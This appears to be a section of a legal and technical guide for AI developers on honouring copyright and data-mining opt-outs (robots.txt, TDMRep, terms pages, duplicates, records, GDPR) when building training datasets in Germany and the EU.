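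| Stage | Required by law | Added by the Code | Only prudent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fetching | Lawful access; no copying of validly reserved works | Follow robots.txt, leave paywalls intact, avoid recognised pirate sites | Respect refusals addressed to other training crawlers; read terms pages |
| On receipt | Discard files that arrive with a valid reservation | Respect other protocols that qualify | Look for signals before saving anything to disk |
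| Datasets from others | A legal basis for the developer's own copy | Nothing, unless the supplier crawled on the developer's behalf | Check every site again |
| Duplicates | Unsettled | Nothing | Extend the owner's reservation to matching copies |
| New training run | Probably permission for new copies of works reserved in the meantime | Nothing specific | Repeat the checks shortly before building the dataset |
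| Complaint | Stop infringing; delete unlawful copies | A contact point and a diligent answer | Keep the work out of later datasets even if the old copy was lawful |

The steps below assume a commercial developer that copies in Germany and cannot use the research exception.

### Before the crawler fetches anything

The developer first excludes web addresses it has no lawful access to, such as articles behind a paywall it hasn't paid for. It should also exclude shadow libraries, including those no court has ruled on yet.

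For each remaining host, the crawler fetches robots.txt and the TDMRep site file. The developer then has to decide whether to respect rules that address somebody else's crawler, which RFC 9309 does not require. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) covers the 50 domains that contributed most to the English part of a web-scraped dataset of pictures and captions, with about 11.6 million samples. Sites that blocked GPTBot completely supplied 47% of these samples, while sites that blocked every crawler they didn't name supplied less than 2%. A new company with an unknown crawler could therefore have downloaded much of what OpenAI had to leave alone.

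The team behind Apertus, a family of open language models from Swiss universities, dropped a site if its robots.txt blocked any one of eleven AI crawlers or blocked all crawlers (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025). Checking for GPTBot alone would have caught about 82% of the English documents that the team counted as blocked.

Blocking a few named AI bots probably doesn't legally reserve a site's rights against other companies, since the Amsterdam court did not accept such rules as a reservation against a company they didn't name. But the owner of a site that blocks five training crawlers is unlikely to want a sixth. That inference is weaker if the site names only one operator's crawlers. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, crawled 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites in October 2026 and found that between 20% and 42% of those that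 opt out by blocking crawlers, depending on the country, do this.

Under Article 4, a missing robots.txt file shows only that a site has not reserved its rights in that file. The site may still have reserved them in an HTTP header, an HTML tag or its terms, so a developer cannot take the missing file as permission. The Apertus team did take it as permission.

To read a site's terms, a developer fetches the page and has a language model look for a ban on mining. Excluding the sites that ban it loses very little data, since Lawenda estimates that opt-outs in terms pages affect between 0.005% and 0.092% of reachable sites. The expense is in checking the terms, and a developer that skips this is relying on courts not to accept prose notices as valid opt-outs.

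### When a file arrives

Before it writes anything to disk, the software should read the response headers, then the tags in the page, then any metadata inside the file. It has to read a picture's data mining field before resizing the picture. If it finds a refusal, it discards the file and logs the address, the time and the signal.

Developers also need a rule for faulty signals. Under the TDMRep specification, a site that sends "tdm-reservation: true" instead of "tdm-reservation: 1" has sent no signal. A court might still find that the owner expressly reserved the rights and that any competent software could have understood the reservation. The safe course is to honour any recognisable refusal, even one with a formatting mistake.

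The same goes for conflicting signals: if robots.txt admits the crawler and a header reserves mining, the developer should follow the header.

### Datasets from other people

Many developers do not crawl most of their data themselves. They download Common Crawl's archive or a dataset derived from it, or they buy a collection. The download is a new copy, and the developer needs its own legal basis for it.

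A developer can't rely on its data supplier's compliance to establish its own. Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, follows the rules that apply to it, but Lawenda found that only 18% to 53% of the sites that opt out by blocking crawlers also block CCBot. The archive can therefore contain many sites that block GPTBot or ClaudeBot. It also holds pages from years when those sites blocked no crawlers.

The developer should therefore run the site-level checks again on the date of its own download, and ask the supplier for each file's original address, collection date and headers. If the supplier kept only extracted text, the developer can look for the headers and tags only by requesting the page again. A contract in which the supplier guarantees that it respected all reservations can help the developer recover money from the supplier, but it is not a defence against the photographer.

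The supplier also needs a right to pass on the files, which Article 4 doesn't give it. If the supplier has no such right, the developer's access may not be lawful. A list of links avoids this problem because the developer fetches each file itself and can check the reservation signals as it does so.

### Duplicates with different signals

Web datasets contain many copies of the same text. Developers usually keep one copy and delete the rest, because repetition wastes computing power and encourages memorisation. If an author reserves her rights in an essay on her own site and a blog reprints it without any reservation signal, the deduplication software may keep the blog's copy and delete hers.

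This weakens the developer's best argument. In ordinary crawling, a miner can argue that no software could have connected the blog's copy with a reservation on another site, but here the developer's own software made that connection. No court has decided such a case, but it is prudent to store the signals with each text until the software has removed the duplicates, so that a reservation on one copy can count for the others.

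Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured how much text from a site that blocks AI crawlers remains in a dataset after such sites are removed. They started with FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web text, and removed every site that blocked at least one AI crawler on their list in January 2025. They then looked for passages of 50 consecutive tokens that also appear on nytimes.com, which blocks such crawlers. The filter reduced the share of documents containing such a passage from 0.354% to 0.267%. Manual inspection showed that many of the remaining matches were republished articles.

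Extending every reservation to every match would be a mistake, though. The news site medicalxpress.com also refuses crawlers, but some of its articles are press releases. One match that Fan and colleagues found was a Stanford announcement about a blood test for chronic fatigue syndrome, which an Australian site had also published. Medical Xpress can't reserve rights it doesn't have, and Stanford presumably wants its announcements to spread.

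A workable rule is to extend the reservation to other copies of a text if the reserved page appears to be the original, for example because it is the earliest copy or because the author runs the site. If the software can't determine this, dropping the text removes only one document from the training set.

### Before each training run

A reservation doesn't make earlier copies unlawful, but each new dataset involves new copies, so the developer should repeat its checks before building one. The law sets no interval for these checks. A check from the previous month should be easy to defend, and one from the previous year much less so.

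A check for opt-outs can quickly go out of date. Shoptet, a Czech platform for online shops, introduced a default setting that writes "ai-train=no" into its customers' robots.txt files. Lawenda used archived copies of 25 shops to date the change to between mid-August and mid-September 2026. By October, this template accounted for 78% of the AI opt-outs on Lawenda's Czech list. A developer that checked Czech sites in July and built its dataset in October without checking again would have missed most of their opt-outs.

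As with DeviantArt's "noai" default, it is legally unsettled whether this setting counts as the owner's decision. Owners can change it, but some may never have seen it. A developer can't find out which owners chose the setting, so the only practical policy is to respect it in every shop.

Some developers already apply later reservations to older copies. The Apertus team used the robots.txt files of January 2025 to filter crawls from 2013 to 2024. *Bielik 11B v3* (2026), a report on a language model trained mainly on Polish and English text, describes a broader check of robots.txt, mining tags and terms of service. If a site reserves its rights after the first collection, the team excludes that site's data from all future versions of the model.

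A developer that did its own crawling years ago has to check the signals at the time of the first copy as well as the current ones. For example, a newspaper may have blocked crawlers in its robots.txt file in 2023 and lifted the ban in 2025 after signing licences with a few companies. Today's file would no longer show the ban, although the copy from 2023 was unlawful. Checking past signals is often possible for large sites, because the Internet Archive keeps old versions of robots.txt. Fan and colleagues used them to reconstruct when each of 19 major domains began to block AI crawlers.

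### After a complaint

When a rightholder complains, the developer has to find out whether it has the work, when it made the copy and what rights reservation, if any, the source carried on that day. It should search by file hash and by matching text or fingerprints as well as by URL, since the copy may have come from somebody else's site.

- If a valid reservation existed when the developer made the copy, it must delete the file and everything made from it.
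- If the reservation came later, the developer may keep the old copy for now but should leave the work out of the next dataset.
- If it is unclear who owns the work, the developer can ask for evidence and set the work aside in the meantime, which costs it almost nothing.

In each case the developer should add the work to an exclusion list that the software applies to every later crawl and purchased dataset. Otherwise the developer will collect the same picture again with the next download.

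The developer should also test whether its models have memorised the work. Fan and colleagues did this for 12,800 New York Times articles by giving each model the first 128, 256 or 512 tokens of an article and measuring the longest stretch of the original in its continuation. A developer can run the same test on a single essay in seconds. A short match doesn't prove that the model contains no copy, since another prompt might make the model reproduce the text.

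### Records that would stand up in court

The developer has the burden of proof, so its records must show that there was no valid reservation. A log entry that reads "no reservation found" is weak evidence because it records only the software's conclusion. If the developer has kept the files that the software examined, a court's expert can repeat the check.

| Record | What it helps to prove |
|---|---|
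| Each host's robots.txt and TDMRep site file as received, with the time, including "not found" responses | The site had no reservation there on that day |
| The response headers and the code at the top of each page | The page carried no header or tag |
| The terms page, the software that read it and its answer | Why the developer did or didn't treat a notice as a reservation |
| The filter rules and crawler names in use on each date | The policy existed in practice |
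| A list of the files in each dataset, with address, date, source and hash | Which copy went into which training run |
| Deletions and complaints | The developer kept nothing longer than it needed and reacted to objections |

These records take little space. Assuming 5 kilobytes per file, the robots.txt files of ten million sites take up 50 gigabytes. Assuming 1 kilobyte of headers per file, the headers of 5.85 billion files take up just under 6 terabytes, which fits on one large hard disk.

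A rightholder may object that the developer could have backdated the log. A qualified electronic time stamp, which accredited providers sell, answers this objection because EU law presumes that its date is accurate. The developer can combine a day's records into one hash and have the provider stamp that. Either side can also check the records against public web archives. For example, a photographer can use them to show that her robots.txt file excluded crawlers on a date when the developer says it didn't.

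No law requires developers to keep these records in this form. The Code requires a written copyright policy, which shows what a company intended, but a court will want to know what its crawler did on a particular day.

### A thousand pages under three policies

Suppose the developer has a list of 1,000 freely accessible pages in December 2026. All numbers in this example are invented, including the chance that a court would find infringement if the developer copied a page from each group.

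| Group | Pages | Chance of infringement |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt excludes the developer's crawler | 80 | 90% |
| robots.txt excludes only other AI crawlers | 60 | 20% |
| TDMRep header or tag with the value 1 | 30 | 70% |
| Ban on mining only in the site's terms | 50 | 40% |
| No signal, but a copy of a work reserved on another page in the list | 20 | 40% |
| No signal, but a copy of a work reserved somewhere else | 20 | 10% |
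| No reservation anywhere | 740 | 0% |

The lax policy follows only the robots.txt rules for the developer's own crawler. The middle policy also drops sites that block other AI crawlers and pages with a TDMRep signal. The strict policy also uses a language model to read sites' terms and extends reservations to duplicates of the reserved content.

| | Lax | Middle | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages kept | 920 | 830 | 760 |
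| Of these, pages with some reservation | 180 | 90 | 20 |
| Expected infringements | 63 | 30 | 2 |

Of the lax policy's 63 infringements, 12 come from the sites that block other crawlers, 21 from tagged pages, 20 from prose notices and 10 from copies. The middle policy gives up 90 pages and avoids 33 infringements. The strict policy gives up another 70 pages and avoids 28 more, so on these numbers moving from the middle policy to the strict one is just as worthwhile as moving from the lax policy to the middle one.

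That result depends on the 40% chance assumed for prose notices. If the chance is only 10%, the strict policy avoids 13 infringements for the same 70 pages, and some developers will prefer to take the risk. The figures for both prose and TDMRep would be lower if a court followed the Danish appeal ruling, since scrapers don't typically look for either.

The lax policy is close to the minimum under the Code, because the EU hasn't agreed on any protocol besides robots.txt. A signatory could keep its promise about robots.txt and still infringe copyright on dozens of pages. It is doubtful that such a policy satisfies the AI Act, which refers to "state-of-the-art technologies". The middle policy is easier to defend before the AI Office. The strict policy is the only one that takes account of LG Hamburg's view of prose notices, though it doesn't eliminate the legal risk.

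Real lists contain far fewer reservations. Lawenda found that the share of sites with opt-outs ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. More than 93% of these opt-outs relied mainly on crawler rules or Content Signals in robots.txt, and at most 1.73% relied mainly on TDMRep. The middle and strict policies would therefore exclude few additional pages because of tags and terms. Most of the remaining risk probably comes from republished copies, which no site-level check can find.

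### What compliance costs

Fan and colleagues tested the claim, sometimes made by developers, that they can't train good models if they respect every opt-out. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, one using the full FineWeb-Edu collection and another using the filtered version, which had 8% fewer tokens. On ten common tests of language and general knowledge, the unfiltered model averaged 42.5% and the filtered one 42.8%, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers then excluded 1,158 news publishers, whether or not they had opted out, which removed another 4% of the tokens. The average was 42.6%.

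The filtered model did worse on facts from tables and lists, on statements altered to mislead a model, and on medicine. The researchers took a filtered model that had already seen 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on 100 billion more, with or without the medical sites that refuse crawlers. With those sites, its score on questions about biomedical research rose from 61.4% to 63.0%, and its score on public health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. Medical publishers' content may therefore be worth licensing.

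The study compares like with like, which few others do, but there are two reasons not to conclude that opt-outs have no effect on model performance. The models are tiny by current standards, and the researchers leave open whether the gap grows with size. They also attribute the lack of effect from removing news partly to republication. If so, compliance made little difference because the reserved articles were still in the dataset under other addresses. A developer that also removed those copies might see a larger loss in performance.

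Hernández-Cano and colleagues show that the filter works at a larger scale. They trained Apertus, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens after removing sites that had opted out. The filter reduced the English collection from 4.9 to 4.5 trillion tokens and the multilingual one from 47 to 45 trillion. At its release in September 2025, Apertus scored highest among fully open models on multilingual tests. The team didn't train an unfiltered version for comparison, so the report shows that compliance is feasible but doesn't measure how filtering affects performance.

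The Apertus filter covered robots.txt but not HTTP headers, HTML tags or terms of service, and the team checked only the one million English and one million non-English domains with the most text, so a stricter policy would have removed somewhat more data.

The losses of 8% and 4% exceed most of the shares of sites opting out in Lawenda's data, partly because large sites opt out more often. In that data, sites on a popularity ranking opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as other sites. The Apertus figures are nearly two years old, and the losses may grow considerably once sites begin to use the new token against AI training.

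### Data protection as a second reason

Web pages often contain names, photographs and opinions of identifiable people, so a developer that copies those pages usually has to comply with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as well. Private developers mostly rely on its "legitimate interest" ground, which applies only if the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh the developer's interest in the data.

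The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, adopted its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* in July 2026. The draft advises developers to exclude websites that clearly oppose scraping through technical measures such as robots.txt, ai.txt or CAPTCHAs. One reason is that developers must collect no more personal data than necessary. The other is that people who know a site blocks scrapers are less likely to expect scrapers to process their data. In the board's example, if a platform uses robots.txt and CAPTCHAs and expressly rules out AI development, its users cannot reasonably expect third parties to train AI on their posts.

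Under the GDPR, a robots.txt rule can weigh against the developer even if it fails as an express reservation under copyright law. The person whose data is collected needn't be a rightholder, and it doesn't matter whether the rule mentions mining or whether the operator only wanted to protect its server. The European Data Protection Board says that a missing robots.txt file doesn't amount to consent.

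The guidelines also connect copyright and data protection. In their example, the balance of interests may generally favour a developer that uses only openly accessible sources, leaves out works whose owners have objected to mining, takes steps against memorisation and publishes its sources. A developer that ignores a reservation doesn't automatically breach the GDPR, but it can't rely on this example.

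Several of the board's recommendations match the records a developer needs for copyright. The board recommends that developers record when they scraped the data. It also considers it good practice to publish a searchable list of the domain names and addresses, with the dates of collection. Few developers will want to do this, since the list would also help copyright holders identify whom to sue. A developer that uses someone else's dataset remains responsible for its own processing.

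The guidelines are not final. The consultation ended on 30 October 2026, and details could still change (Rijo, 2026, *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt*). The board repeated the advice about robots.txt in a four-page summary that month, so it probably attaches some importance to it. Courts don't have to follow the guidelines, but the authorities behind them enforce the GDPR, with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That exceeds the AI Act's maximum for providers of general-purpose models. The guidelines cover only private organisations, so a private research institute that may disregard reservations under Article 3 would still have to take them into account.

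### What developers cannot do well yet

No reliable method removes a single work from a trained model. Hernández-Cano and colleagues review the available techniques. Output filters leave the text in the parameters, where the Munich court would still treat it as a copy. Unlearning, which adjusts the parameters to suppress particular content, requires the developer to know exactly which examples to remove, works case by case and can damage the model's other abilities. Training a model not to recite its data is also unreliable, since researchers have recovered thousands of training passages from such models by training them a little further. The EDPB accepts that developers can't easily delete personal data from a finished model. The dependable solution is to retrain the model without the work, but developers won't do that for a single essay.

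*Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) points out that rightholders can't opt out every copy of a work. A developer can match copies within its own data, but until there is a working registry, it can't look up reservations on sites it has never visited.

Preventing memorisation works better than trying to undo it. The Apertus team used Goldfish loss, a method in which the training program ignores about 2% of the tokens when it calculates the model's error. Whether it skips a token depends on the 50 tokens up to that point, so it skips the same ones in most copies of a passage, and the model is never trained to predict the complete text. The finished models did not reproduce test passages verbatim, even those repeated 128 times in the training data. In trials with smaller models, the method barely affected general performance, though the largest of these models still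 slightly memorised the most repeated texts.

The Code doesn't require such methods. Communia points out that the final version dropped a measure against memorisation in the model itself and kept only safeguards against infringing output. For a developer that operates in Germany, the Munich judgment is a better reason to use these methods than the Code. They don't replace the earlier checks, because a model that can't reproduce an essay may still have been trained on an unlawful copy of it.
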